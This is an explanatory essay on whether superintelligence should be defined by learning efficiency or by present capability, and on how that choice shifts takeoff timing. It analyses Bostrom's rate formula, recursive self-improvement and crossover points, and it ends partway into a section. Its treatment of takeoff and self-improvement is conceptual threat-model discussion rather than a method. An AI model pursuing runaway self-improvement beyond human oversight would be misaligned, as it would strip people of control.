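# Should superintelligence be defined by learning efficiency or by present capability, and what follows for takeoff

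## What does it mean to define superintelligence by learning or by capability?

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence that greatly exceeds people across a very wide range of intellectual work. Researchers disagree about what to measure when comparing AI with people. A capability-based definition ranks systems by their present capability, meaning the tasks they can perform without further learning, regardless of how they gained the ability. A learning-based definition ranks systems by how quickly and widely they acquire new skills.

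People who learn fast usually end up able to do a lot, but in software, learning speed and capability can be separated. Engineers can freeze a trained system, which then performs as well as before but learns nothing more, and they could in principle build a very fast learner that has not yet learned anything.

### Good's and Bostrom's definitions

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Most later definitions of superintelligence resemble his. Designing machines is one of those activities, so Good expected such a machine to design better machines, which would in turn design even better ones. This process is now called recursive self-improvement.

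In the short essay *Superintelligence* (2009), the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested that human brain power is arguably the main limit on how fast civilisation develops, which is why a machine with more of it would matter so much. His 2014 book of the same name defines superintelligence as an intellect whose "cognitive performance" is far above that of people in "virtually all domains of interest" (quoted in Benthall, 2017, *Don't Fear the Reaper*).

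Good and Bostrom both define superintelligence by performance. Neither limits how much data, time or computation a machine may use to reach that performance, so a machine that had to practise each skill for the equivalent of a thousand human lifetimes would still qualify. But learning is itself an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity would also surpass them at learning, and would meet both kinds of definition. The two kinds give different results for systems that do most human work superbly but learn badly, and for systems that learn superbly but cannot yet do much.

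Good had imagined a lopsided system of his own three years before his 1965 definition of ultraintelligence. Good (1962) thought the main problem was perhaps to build a machine with the "latent intelligence" of a small lizard. A machine at the level of a human baby would then cost many times more, and a "baby Newton" only a little more than that. People would educate the baby Newton, teach it how it was made and ask it to design a larger and more economical machine. It could have done no physics when its makers first switched it on, so by the 1965 definition it would not have been ultraintelligent until its education was well advanced.

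Bostrom's book also takes some account of potential. Katja Grace, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, summarised it for an online reading group. Her *Superintelligence 5* describes his three forms of superintelligence: one that thinks very fast, one made up of many smaller intellects working together, and one that can do intellectual tasks that people in practice cannot. Each has a different "direct reach", the tasks it is especially good at from the start, although each could eventually lead to the others. Bostrom was therefore aware of the gap between what a system does now and what it might come to do, but his definition mentions only performance.

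### Two axes: do or learn, and how wide a range

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and Shwartz-Ziv offer a way to classify definitions like these. They developed it for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a looser term for AI that roughly matches people in all areas, but it also works for superintelligence.

The paper classifies definitions by whether an AI can already *do* tasks or can *learn* to do them, and by which tasks count: anything at all, anything important, anything humans can do, or anything important that humans can do. OpenAI's charter, which describes systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work", falls under "do" and important human tasks. The researcher François Chollet measures intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires skills, so his definition falls under "learn", as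 does the paper's own proposal, Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence.

Good and Bostrom both define superintelligence by what a system can do, but they cover different ranges of tasks. Good's definition covers any intellectual work that people can do. Bostrom's "domains of interest" is closer to "anything important", and could include work that no human does.

Range matters whether superintelligence is defined by learning or by capability. Goldfeder and colleagues point out that Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever, is weak beside the best chess programs. Those programs are still not superintelligent, because they can only play chess. A program that could learn to master any board game in an afternoon, but could learn nothing else, would fail a learning-based definition for the same reason.

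### Four ways in which AI systems learn

"Learning" covers several different processes in current AI, and they do not all happen at the same time or leave the same trace.

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text and other data. Given the words "The Danube flows into the Black", the model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and the training program then adjusts the model's parameters, the stored numbers that determine its output, to make "Sea" more likely. Repeating this across the text teaches the model geography, grammar and much else. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and Safe Superintelligence, told Dwarkesh Patel in the interview *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* that pretraining is appealing because there is a great deal of data and developers do not have to think hard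 about which of it to include. Whatever the model retains becomes its prior for later tasks, meaning the knowledge or bias it has before it meets them.

In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and the training program adjusts it according to a score. A model might receive a programming problem, work through thousands of steps and submit a program, which an automatic checker tests. The training program uses the result as the signal for every step. In the simplest version, as Sutskever explained, the model learns nothing until it has produced a complete solution.

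In-context learning means adapting to material in the current session without changing the stored parameters. For example, a user pastes in the rules of a newly invented card game with three sample rounds, and the model plays a fourth round correctly. If the user opens a new session without that material, the model has no information about the game.

Continual learning means acquiring and keeping new knowledge and skills during use, after the main training has ended. For example, if an AI system in an accounts office misreads a supplier's invoices and a colleague corrects it, continual learning lets it read that supplier's invoices properly months later without being corrected again. Sutskever remarked that humans lack a huge amount of knowledge and rely on continual learning instead, and Patel guessed that a new employee at Sutskever's company becomes a net help after about six months.

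Under a capability-based definition, skill from any of these sources counts fully. A model that pretraining and reinforcement learning have made an excellent lawyer counts as one even if it never learns another thing. A learning-based definition instead measures learning efficiency, which is how much skill a system gains per unit of the resources it uses to learn, such as examples, time or computation. (Sample efficiency is learning efficiency measured in examples or data alone.) The result depends heavily on how pretraining is treated. Someone who counts it as part of the learning will find a model inefficient, while someone who treats it as a prior and starts measuring at the next new task may find the same model efficient. A formal measure therefore has to specify whether pretraining counts.

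### Two systems on the same test

Ranking systems by learning efficiency can give the opposite order from ranking them by present capability. In a hypothetical test of 100 professional tasks, System A scores 90 and never improves, while System B scores 40 but halves its errors every week.

B starts with 60 errors, so after *t* weeks its score is

score of B = 100 − 60 × (1/2)^*t*

B therefore scores 70 after one week, 85 after two and 92.5 after three. A always makes 10 errors, so B matches A when 60 × (1/2)^*t* = 10, or 2^*t* = 6, which happens after about 2.6 weeks.

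On day one, A ranks first by 50 points under a capability-based definition, while B ranks first under a learning-based one because A does not learn. From the third week on, B also leads on capability.

Suppose that the best human professionals score 80 and that a score of 95 would count as greatly exceeding them. A outperforms them from the start but never reaches 95. B overtakes them after about 1.6 weeks and reaches 95 after about 3.6 weeks.

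The example assumes that B's errors keep halving indefinitely, which favors B. Suppose instead that B cannot learn 12 of the 100 tasks, and halves its errors only on the other 48 that it gets wrong at first. B's score then approaches 88 and never reaches A's. Ranking B as the more capable system in the long run, based on its first week, would be a forecast, and in this case a wrong one. The weekly scores also don't show how much data B needs to improve. It might need a hundred worked examples a week or a hundred million, and only the smaller number would count as efficient use of data.

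B takes longer to catch up with A if it must learn many professions. If there are 50 professions and A scores 90 in all of them, B would need about 130 weeks, or two and a half years, to match A in every one by studying them one at a time. Copies of B could cut that time sharply by studying in parallel and pooling what they learned.

### Takeoff and Bostrom's rate formula

Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, and its speed is how long this takes. Bostrom sorted the possibilities by duration, as Grace sets out in *Superintelligence 6*: a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. He thought a fast or moderate takeoff likely. To reason about the speed he used a simple formula:

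rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

or d*I*/d*t* = *O*/*R*. Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Grace describes the equation as true by definition. It predicts nothing until someone adds assumptions about how *O* and *R* behave.

Benthall works through two sets of assumptions. In both, the effort is *O* = α*I* + β, where α*I* is the system's own contribution, which grows with its intelligence, and β is the fixed contribution of outsiders such as human researchers. If recalcitrance is a constant *k*, then

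d*I*/d*t* = (α*I* + β)/*k*

and intelligence grows exponentially, because every gain adds to the effort behind the next. Without the system's own contribution (α = 0) the growth would be a straight line. Benthall then lets recalcitrance rise in proportion with intelligence too, as it would if the easy improvements came first and the later ones took longer to find. The top and bottom of the fraction now grow together, the rate settles towards a constant, and growth ends up linear, with no explosion.

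Benthall is too harsh in adding that Bostrom does not mention the possibility of recalcitrance rising with intelligence. *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's (MIRI's) reply to a critic, quotes Bostrom discussing a trajectory that reaches infinity at 18 months and saying that recalcitrance would stop being constant near the physical limits of information processing, "if not sooner". According to MIRI, he also called his equations "intended for illustration only". Benthall makes a stronger point in noting that Bostrom gives no units for intelligence, effort or recalcitrance, so nobody can calculate a date from the formula.

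Bostrom also describes a crossover point, after which the system's own actions drive most of its further improvement. In Benthall's notation, this is where α*I* becomes larger than β. Grace illustrates how far an ordinary project is from crossover. If Google makes its search 10% faster and its staff spend 0.5% of their working hours searching, they save 0.05% of their time, and the next improvement arrives 1.0005 times as fast. She found Bostrom's case for a faster takeoff weak on this point. More people and money may well flow into AI once it reaches human level, but it is a much bigger step for one project to supply more useful input to its own improvement than the rest of the world does.

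### How the definition moves the dates

The two definitions set different start and end points for timing a takeoff. Under a capability-based definition, takeoff starts when AI can do roughly what people can do and ends when it does far better across a very wide range of tasks. Under a learning-based definition, it starts when AI learns new tasks roughly as well as people and ends when it learns them far better, even if there is a lot it has not yet learned.

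Sutskever describes a first superintelligence as "a superintelligent 15-year-old", a keen student who does not know very much and goes out to learn to be a programmer or a doctor. Suppose a laboratory finished such a system in January 2030, and it matched human professionals in most occupations by the middle of 2031 and far surpassed them by 2033. Takeoff would have ended in January 2030 under the learning-based definition, but lasted from 2031 to 2033 under the capability-based one. Now suppose instead that the 2030 system already outdid professionals at nearly everything, but could not learn once deployed and needed months of retraining on vast amounts of data for each new field. Takeoff would then be complete under the capability-based definition, but would not have begun under the learning-based one.

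The *I* in Bostrom's formula is ambiguous in the same way. If it stands for present capability, it rises with everything the system studies; if it stands for learning efficiency, it rises when the system's way of learning improves, and study alone may not change it. One of Bostrom's examples of low recalcitrance is a human-level AI that rapidly reads the whole internet and becomes much more capable, but this would not necessarily make it any better at learning.

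Grace doubted that the leap would happen, asking why a system would reach human level before it had read most of the internet. She was right about language models, which get much of their capability from the text they read in pretraining. Her objection has less force against Sutskever's student, which would learn at a superhuman rate before it had read most of the available text.

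## Why define superintelligence by how well a system learns?

In 2025 and 2026, several researchers, including Sutskever, described superintelligence as a kind of learner. They agree that the system need not know much at the start, but differ over how fast it must learn, what it must be able to learn, and whether it must work out for itself what to study and how.

### Four descriptions of a superhuman learner

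Sutskever came to the idea through the term AGI. He told Patel that people adopted the term in reaction to "narrow" AI, such as the chess programs that could beat Garry Kasparov but do nothing else. The natural opposite was a system that could do everything. Pretraining then seemed like a way to build one, because more of it made a model better at almost everything. Sutskever thinks the concept of AGI and the idea of reaching it through pretraining both overshot, because by the standard of doing everything, "a human being is not an AGI". He expects a superintelligence to learn each job as people do, through a period of trial and error after its release.

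Patel suggested that this meant a mind that can learn to do every job in the economy, rather than one that already knows how, and Sutskever said yes. In a University of Toronto speech reported in TechRadar's *Quote of the day*, Sutskever described the end point in terms of capability, predicting that "AI will do all the things that we can do". The two statements are compatible if a company releases a system that can learn every job and that system later becomes able to do them all.

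Rafael Rafailov, a reinforcement learning researcher at the start-up Thinking Machines Lab, predicted that the first superintelligence would be "a superhuman learner", though he did not offer this as a definition. In an October 2025 talk in San Francisco, reported by VentureBeat, he said it would propose its own theories, design experiments to test them and learn from the results. He thinks today's models cannot do this because of how developers train them. A developer gives the model a hard maths problem, rewards it for a solution and discards any useful idea it found on the way, so the model has to find the same idea again for the next problem. This criticism is a little unfair, since the reward does change the model's parameters. Rafailov would instead give the model a graduate textbook, have it work through the chapters and exercises in order, and reward it for how much it improves.

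Steven Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, defines a superintelligence as a system that figures things out much better and faster than people in essentially all domains. He emphasizes the ability to work out unfamiliar things without help. He imagines a large group of very fast AI systems that are unfamiliar with cryptocurrency. They could not answer a question about it immediately, but after a day of reading and trying out the code, they would understand it better than any human expert. Nobody would have to adapt such a system to a new line of work like industrial design, just as nobody has to redesign a person's brain for it.

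Goldfeder and colleagues give the most formal version. They define Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence as intelligence that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks humans cannot do. They measure it by how fast it acquires new skills. Their abstract narrows the range of human tasks to "anything important that we can do", which would leave out a task like memorising an old telephone directory. They also expect AIs to specialise, and write that the AI that folds proteins should not be the one that folds laundry, whereas Sutskever has in mind a single model that learns many jobs after deployment.

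These descriptions leave open how to build the system. Rafailov believes that developers already have most of the core architecture but lack the right data and objectives. Byrnes thinks language models will never reach superintelligence, and expects a more brain-like algorithm to reach it suddenly. Goldfeder and colleagues favour systems that learn a compact model of how the world works and use it to plan. Sutskever believes that some principle of machine learning explains why people learn so well, but would not discuss his ideas about it publicly.

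### Speed, range and self-direction

A system could learn quickly within only one field, or it could be able to learn anything but need engineers to prepare its training material. The four descriptions set different requirements on these points.

| Description | Speed | Range | Self-direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sutskever | Learns quickly; no figure | Every job in the economy | Partial: people send it to a job, where it learns by trial and error |
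| Rafailov | Learns "very efficiently"; no figure | Broad, including research, computer use and robots | Required: it proposes its own theories and experiments |
| Byrnes | Much faster than people | Essentially all domains | Required: it works things out without help |
| Goldfeder and colleagues | The only measure; no unit or threshold | Any task humans can do, plus useful ones they cannot | Not part of the definition |

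Learning fast can mean taking little time or needing few examples (sample efficiency). Suppose one system learns to read chest X-rays in two days from a million labelled images, and another takes three weeks but needs only 200. A hospital might prefer the first system for a common illness, but only the second could learn to detect a disease with 300 recorded cases. Goldfeder and colleagues refer to both "speed and efficiency" in their closing discussion, but they do not say how to combine them, how much a system may know beforehand, or how well it must perform before it counts as having learned.

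The cryptocurrency example has the same ambiguity. Byrnes notes that one day would be months or years of subjective time for such fast systems, so they might read as much as a diligent human student and finish sooner. He also expects them to learn with more depth and insight than people, but faster hardware alone could explain the speed in the example.

LeCun, one of Goldfeder's co-authors, has at times set a stricter standard than fast learning. The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity in the foothills of the singularity* reports his view that a system shows intelligence when it solves new problems without prior training. He cited a paraphrase of the psychologist Jean Piaget: "Intelligence is not what you know, it's what you do when you don't know." Solving an unfamiliar problem at first sight requires no learning from practice, so a system could meet LeCun's standard and still be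 slow to learn a trade.

Self-direction matters because a system without it needs someone else to arrange its learning. Patel pointed out that a senior researcher can train a junior one by talking and showing code, whereas developers have to build a task with an automatic score for each thing they want a model to learn. Sutskever's explanation is that people can score themselves using a value function, which estimates how well a task is going before it is finished. A chess player who loses a piece knows at once that something went wrong, and a teenage driver can tell how badly the drive is going.

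Sutskever suspects that emotions are part of this. He recalled reading about a man who stopped feeling emotion after brain damage. The man remained articulate and could still solve puzzles, but he took hours to choose a pair of socks and made very bad financial decisions. One remembered case is thin evidence about AI. But even if emotions play no part, a system that needs engineers to write a scoring program for every job can learn only the jobs they have prepared, however fast it is, so its lack of self-direction also limits its range.

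### People as learners, and the dispute with Hassabis

The argument from human beings is that people have specialized knowledge but can learn much outside their specialty. A heart surgeon usually cannot rewire a house, but could probably have learned to be an electrician, just as an electrician could probably have learned heart surgery. That potential is a large part of what we mean by calling them intelligent.

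This argument works well against any definition of *human-level* AI that requires competence in every human job, since no human could do every job. It has less force for superintelligence, which is supposed to exceed people by a wide margin, so Good's definition isn't flawed just because nobody alive could meet it.

Goldfeder and colleagues go further and argue that people are specialists even as learners. Evolution made us good at what survival required, such as walking and recognising objects. Those tasks are hard for computers, while chess, which is hard for us, is easy for them, a contrast known as Moravec's paradox. LeCun told a summit in India in February 2026 that people seem general to themselves because they can only imagine problems they can understand, according to Hindustan Times' *Human race years away from artificial general intelligence*.

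Byrnes draws nearly the opposite lesson from evolution. Humans invented farming, science, computers and rockets with one brain design that has not changed much since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. None of these inventions had an obvious connection to life on the African savannah. People look narrow compared with a chess program but extremely broad compared with any other animal. Two supporters of a learning-based definition can therefore still disagree about how general humans are.

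Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, rejects the claim that people are narrow. In December 2025, after Yann LeCun called the concept of general intelligence "complete BS" on a podcast, Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect", according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. Hassabis said LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, the ability to act intelligently in every environment a computer could simulate. He argued that brains are general in the same way as a Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory that can carry out any computation. He thinks a brain could learn anything computable if it had enough time, memory and data.

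Goldfeder and colleagues answer that time, memory and attention are always limited, and that within those limits people can handle only a sliver of the possible problems. A small calculation gives an idea of the scale. A rule that answers yes or no for every combination of *n* yes/no facts has 2^*n* combinations to cover, so there are

number of possible rules = 2^(2^*n*)

Ten facts already allow about 10^308 rules. With 60 facts, writing down a single arbitrary rule takes 2^60 bits, or about 144 million gigabytes. No brain could memorise most rules of that size. But nearly all of them are patternless tables that nobody would want to learn, so the calculation shows only that people are not universal learners. It does not establish how wide a range of problems they can learn when those problems have some structure.

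Hassabis's argument does not give a usable definition either. *Musk backs Hassabis in public clash with LeCun over general intelligence* (Particle News) reports that he said today's large AI models, like brains, approximate Turing machines, and that he accepted that real systems have to specialise to some extent. Yet at Davos in January 2026 he called current systems "nowhere near" human-level AGI (Fortune, 2026). If brains and current models can both learn anything in principle, they must differ in what they can do or learn with limited resources. That makes the question one of efficiency again, as LeCun wanted.

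### What the No Free Lunch theorem rules out

Goldfeder and colleagues also rely on the No Free Lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. It implies that no learning method is best for every problem. To see why, suppose that whether a patient needs a drug depends on two yes/no facts, fever and cough. There are four kinds of patient and 16 possible rules for who gets the drug. A learner sees the right answer for three kinds of patient and has to predict the fourth.

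Two of the 16 rules fit what the learner has seen, but they disagree about the fourth kind, so any guess about it is right under one rule and wrong under the other. Averaged over all 16 rules, every learner is right half the time. A learner can do better than chance only if some rules are more likely than others and it is biased towards the likely ones.

The paper uses the theorem to argue against definitions that cover anything computable. It also argues that if a system divides a fixed amount of energy among more and more tasks, the share for each approaches zero. This argument assumes the tasks have little in common. A system that has learned Spanish already knows some of what it needs for Portuguese. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that training on related tasks together can help, though it can also hurt when the tasks compete for the same parameters.

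Under the No Free Lunch theorem, no system can learn everything quickly either, because any bias that speeds up learning on some problems slows it down on others. Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence avoids this problem by covering only human tasks and useful ones. A capability-based definition can do the same, and Bostrom's is already limited to "domains of interest". The theorem is a good reason to restrict either kind of definition to certain tasks, but not a reason to prefer learning to capability.

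It also means that a fast learner cannot be a blank slate. Sutskever told Patel that evolution probably gave people a very strong prior for sight and movement. He believes that at five he could already recognise cars well enough to drive, although a small child spends most of the time at home and sees little variety. Maths and programming are too recent for evolution to have prepared people for them, but people learn those well too, so he concludes that people may simply have a better way of learning than machines do. By the theorem, even that must rest on some bias, but the bias could be simple and broad, such as expecting similar cases to have similar answers.

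### A list of tasks with no end

One practical reason to define superintelligence by learning is that nobody can test a system on everything. Goldfeder and colleagues require a good definition to be feasible, consistent and assessable, and they fault OpenAI's wording, "most economically valuable work", on assessability. An evaluator would have to keep adding tests as the economy produced new kinds of work. They call testing skills one by one a "Sisyphean endeavor" and propose measuring how quickly a system adapts instead.

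But an evaluator who measures adaptation still has to pick tasks. If a system quickly learns Hungarian, bookkeeping and the viola, nobody yet knows how quickly it would learn plumbing. The usual answer is to test a sample of tasks, as a driving examiner tests a learner on a few roads. Capability tests can use samples too. Learning tests have the added difficulty that each task must be new to the system, and a task stops being new once the system has learned it.

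Someone also has to decide which tasks belong in the sample. For tasks beyond human ability, Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence counts only those with "utility", and the paper leaves others to define that word. It suggests economic value and social agreement as possible criteria, but treats the choice as largely separate from its argument. That separation is hard to accept, because deciphering an extinct script might count by social agreement but hardly at all by economic value. Until someone chooses between the two, an evaluator cannot say whether a system that fails at this task falls short of the definition. On this point the definition does not meet the paper's own requirement that a definition be assessable.

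Byrnes has a better reason to distrust a checklist, which is that a test of what a system can do goes out of date if the system keeps learning after its release. The system might not understand something when tested but work it out a month later. Anyone using the test to judge what the system could do would then need to know how fast it learns as well as its score.

### Practice that does not transfer

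Sutskever distrusts test scores because he has seen models do very well on hard tests and then make elementary mistakes. In one of his examples, a coding model fixes a bug but introduces a second one, then brings back the first when it fixes the second. To explain how this could happen, he asked Patel to imagine two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours, solves every available problem and memorises every technique. The other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Patel thought the student with 100 hours would have the better career, and Sutskever agreed.

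He said that models are like the student with 10,000 hours of practice, only more so, because developers collect every competition problem ever set and then generate more. He also suspects that developers take inspiration from the published tests when choosing what to train on, since they want good results on release day.

Sutskever's story is a thought experiment without data, and it mixes up practice with talent. A student who excels after 100 hours is probably more gifted, which would explain both the quick success and the later career. That student might do even better with another 9,900 hours of practice. The analogy does support treating quick learning in one field as a promising sign for others, and a high score after exhaustive practice as weak evidence of ability outside the test. Both points are reasons to be careful with test scores as evidence, but neither undermines the capability-based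 definition, because a model that fails at ordinary programming work does not greatly exceed people across a wide range of tasks, whatever it scored in competitions.

A result from November 2026 fits the analogy badly. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is about 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. According to Tesla Mag's *« La superintelligence arrive »* (2026), the Lean community said it was fully confident in the proof after several independent checks, although mathematicians do not yet understand why it works. The model could not have been trained on earlier proofs of the hypothesis, because there were none. But developers have trained models very heavily on mathematics, so the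 proof is little evidence of how well they would learn an unfamiliar trade.

Musk responded that superintelligence had arrived. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) quotes a post by LeCun objecting to this. Companies have billions of hours of driving data, he wrote, but still have no car that can drive itself in all conditions, while most 17-year-olds learn to do so in 20 hours of practice. One reader answered that the 17-year-old had already had 17 years of training. That reply is fair if earlier experience counts as part of the learning. Another reader pointed out that driverless cars already carry paying customers. Driving is also mostly perception and control, so a similar gap in law or medicine would be stronger evidence against a claim of superintelligence.

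Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, agreed with Musk that the proof was a turning point. *Superintelligence is arriving* (Raj, 2026) quotes him as saying that models now have the intelligence to surpass humanity in every field, and that what remains is "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation". Rafailov and Byrnes would count part of what remains as a lack of intelligence, because they expect a superintelligence to pick up the know-how and run the experiments by itself.

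## Why define superintelligence by what a system can already do?

A capability-based definition classifies a system by what it can do now, not by what it might learn later. People who favour this kind of definition mostly want to know how AI will affect jobs, science and safety, and they reason that these effects come from the work a system can do. Most of their definitions are for AGI, but the same measures work for superintelligence with a higher threshold. For instance, *From AGI to ASI* (2026) defines superintelligence as general AI with superhuman abilities across virtually all tasks of human interest.

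### OpenAI's Charter

OpenAI's Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". To apply this definition, an evaluator would list the work people do for pay and check whether AI does most of it better. The system must also be autonomous, so software that drafts excellent contracts only when a lawyer guides it through every clause would not qualify.

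The Charter's wording is ambiguous. "Most" could refer to occupations, hours or wages, and a system that outperformed every call-centre worker but no surgeon would score higher if work were measured by hours than by wages. The Charter also does not say whether physical work counts. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) note in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* that OpenAI closed its robotics division in 2021, which suggests that OpenAI does not have physical work in mind.

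Morris and colleagues also object that economic value may not capture abilities like artistic creativity and emotional intelligence, and that a system produces such value only when it is used. An AI legally barred from hospitals would produce no economic value there, however well it could diagnose patients. They would instead count what a system could do if it were deployed.

OpenAI has not settled these questions since. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) repeats the company's mission to make AGI benefit everyone and warns about who might control superintelligence, but he defines neither term.

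### Levels of AGI

Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind replace the single threshold with a scale. They rate a system by how well it performs and by whether it is narrow or general.

| Level | Performance required | Example of a narrow system |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Voice assistants such as Siri |
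| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammar checkers |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, Stockfish |

The percentiles refer to people who have the skill, so an evaluator would compare a system's English writing only with that of fluent, literate adults. A general system gets the level it reaches on most non-physical tasks, even if it does much better on some. In September 2023 the paper rated ChatGPT as Emerging, because it wrote short essays competently but was weak at mathematics and unreliable about facts.

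Superintelligence is the general version of Level 5. The paper places OpenAI's definition of AGI at Level 4, just one level below. Level 5 doesn't quite match the usual idea of superintelligence, because a system could reach it by being only slightly better than the best human at most tasks, rather than greatly better.

One of the paper's principles is to focus on capabilities, not processes. Morris and colleagues also call the ability to learn new skills a key prerequisite for generality, because developers cannot prepare a system for every use in advance. These positions are consistent if learning counts as a capability. An evaluator can give a system the rules of an unfamiliar board game and test how well it then plays, without examining what changed inside it. But Morris and colleagues set no limit on how many examples or how much time the system may use. They also leave open whether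 a benchmark should make any learning task compulsory, which is surprising given that they call learning a prerequisite.

Goldfeder and colleagues object that the framework puts performance ahead of adaptation, and argue that no system with finite resources could meet its standard. This criticism is only partly fair, because Morris and colleagues ask for high performance on most tasks, not all, and they include learning because nobody can train a system for everything beforehand.

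Another criticism is that the two columns, narrow and general, are too coarse. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) propose five degrees of generality, based on how many tasks a system has mastered and how varied they are. Degrees of generality seem right for superintelligence too. A system that surpassed everyone in 60 out of 100 professions would be far from narrow, but calling it superintelligent would hide the fact that it didn't surpass everyone in the other 40.

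### A score out of 100

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI whose thinking is at least as versatile and proficient as a well-educated adult's. It splits thinking into ten abilities taken from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from more than a century of research on human test results. Each ability is worth 10 points, and a system with all 100 points counts as AGI.

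| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Long-term memory storage is the closest of the ten to continual learning. Its sample tasks include naming a person the system met yesterday and formatting a balance sheet to a standard mentioned earlier in the week. Both models scored zero on it. On-the-spot reasoning includes one more point for working out an unstated sorting rule from feedback, which GPT-5 also missed. By this count, learning makes up about 11 of the 100 points.

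Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the total can mislead. A system could score 90 with nothing for long-term storage, and it would have a kind of amnesia that severely limited what it could do. They therefore recommend publishing all ten scores. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) changes the averaging instead, so that a severe weakness pulls the whole result down. If each ability has a score *x* between 0 and 1, the general formula for such an average is

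overall score = ((*x*₁^*p* + … + *x*₁₀^*p*) / 10)^(1/*p*)

With *p* = 1 this is the ordinary average, and lower values of *p* give weak abilities more influence. The amnesiac system has nine scores of 1 and one of 0, so its overall score is 0.9^(1/*p*), which is 90% at *p* = 1, 81% at *p* = 1/2 and 35% at *p* = 1/10. How much an inability to learn matters therefore depends on *p*, and the test results can't be used to determine the right value.

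The published scores are also old. In August 2026, the project page of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) expected ordinary engineering to close most of the gaps, but thought continual learning needed a breakthrough comparable to the one behind the first reasoning models in 2024. Khoja, who also worked on the definition, put the chance of a public model scoring above 95 at 50% by the end of 2028 and 80% by the end of 2030. Such a model would need more than half the points for long-term storage even with perfect scores on everything else, so his forecast depends on considerable progress on learning.

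### Has AI already reached human level?

Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks (2026) argue in a *Nature* comment, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, that AI's present capabilities are enough to count as human-level intelligence and that the evidence is clear.

Goldfeder and colleagues reject this, arguing that language alone does not make a system intelligent. They cite Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak's coffee test, in which a machine must make coffee in a kitchen it has never seen. The objection holds only if physical tasks count, and Morris and colleagues do not require them.

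A more serious problem is that AI systems' abilities are uneven. In 2023 Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig called language models AGI because they could handle so many topics and tasks. Morris and colleagues replied that range is not enough if the answers are often wrong. Models have since become far more reliable at mathematics and programming, but not at everything. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) tests the claim that AI already matches a well-educated adult against the results for 2024 and 2025 systems. It finds that these systems fail the standard because it requires parity across all the abilities and their long-term memory is so poor.

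A person with amnesia is still intelligent, so a defender of Chen and colleagues could fairly argue that a system doesn't need full marks on every ability to count as intelligent. This argument is less convincing when applied to work, since few firms could use an accountant who forgot every client overnight. If Chen and colleagues are right, AI has reached human level, which is well short of superintelligence.

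### Why measure performance at all?

Morris and colleagues agree with Alan Turing that whether a machine can think is a separate question from what it can do. They find capabilities easier to measure than thinking and more important for judging AI's effects. A model that can design a dangerous virus is a threat whether it learned virology from ten papers or ten million. Hendrycks and colleagues list "pandemic AI" and "cyberwarfare AI" as systems that could appear before AGI does.

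Those examples are reasons to measure capability, but they give little support to any definition of superintelligence. A government worried about engineered viruses needs a good virology test, whether or not the system being tested counts as generally intelligent. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* that what a system does in practice also depends on its propensities, such as how willing it is to take risks. And as Byrnes warned, a system that keeps learning can become more capable than it was when tested.

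A practical advantage of performance tests is that evaluators can use them without knowing how a system works. They can give the same exam to a person, a language model and a future brain-like program. To measure learning efficiency, they would also need to know what each had already learned, and Burnell and colleagues note that companies often do not disclose the inner workings of new systems.

Tests can more easily show that a system falls short than that it qualifies. Morris and colleagues can rule a system out by finding tasks that people can typically do and it cannot. To show that a system qualifies, they want a "living benchmark" to which testers keep adding new tasks. They expect the pass mark to be very high but below 100%, since people are not good at everything either, and they decline to name a figure. A living benchmark partly answers the objection of Goldfeder and colleagues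 that the list of tasks never ends, because a system that keeps passing newly added tasks probably has few important gaps.

### Learning once and copying many times

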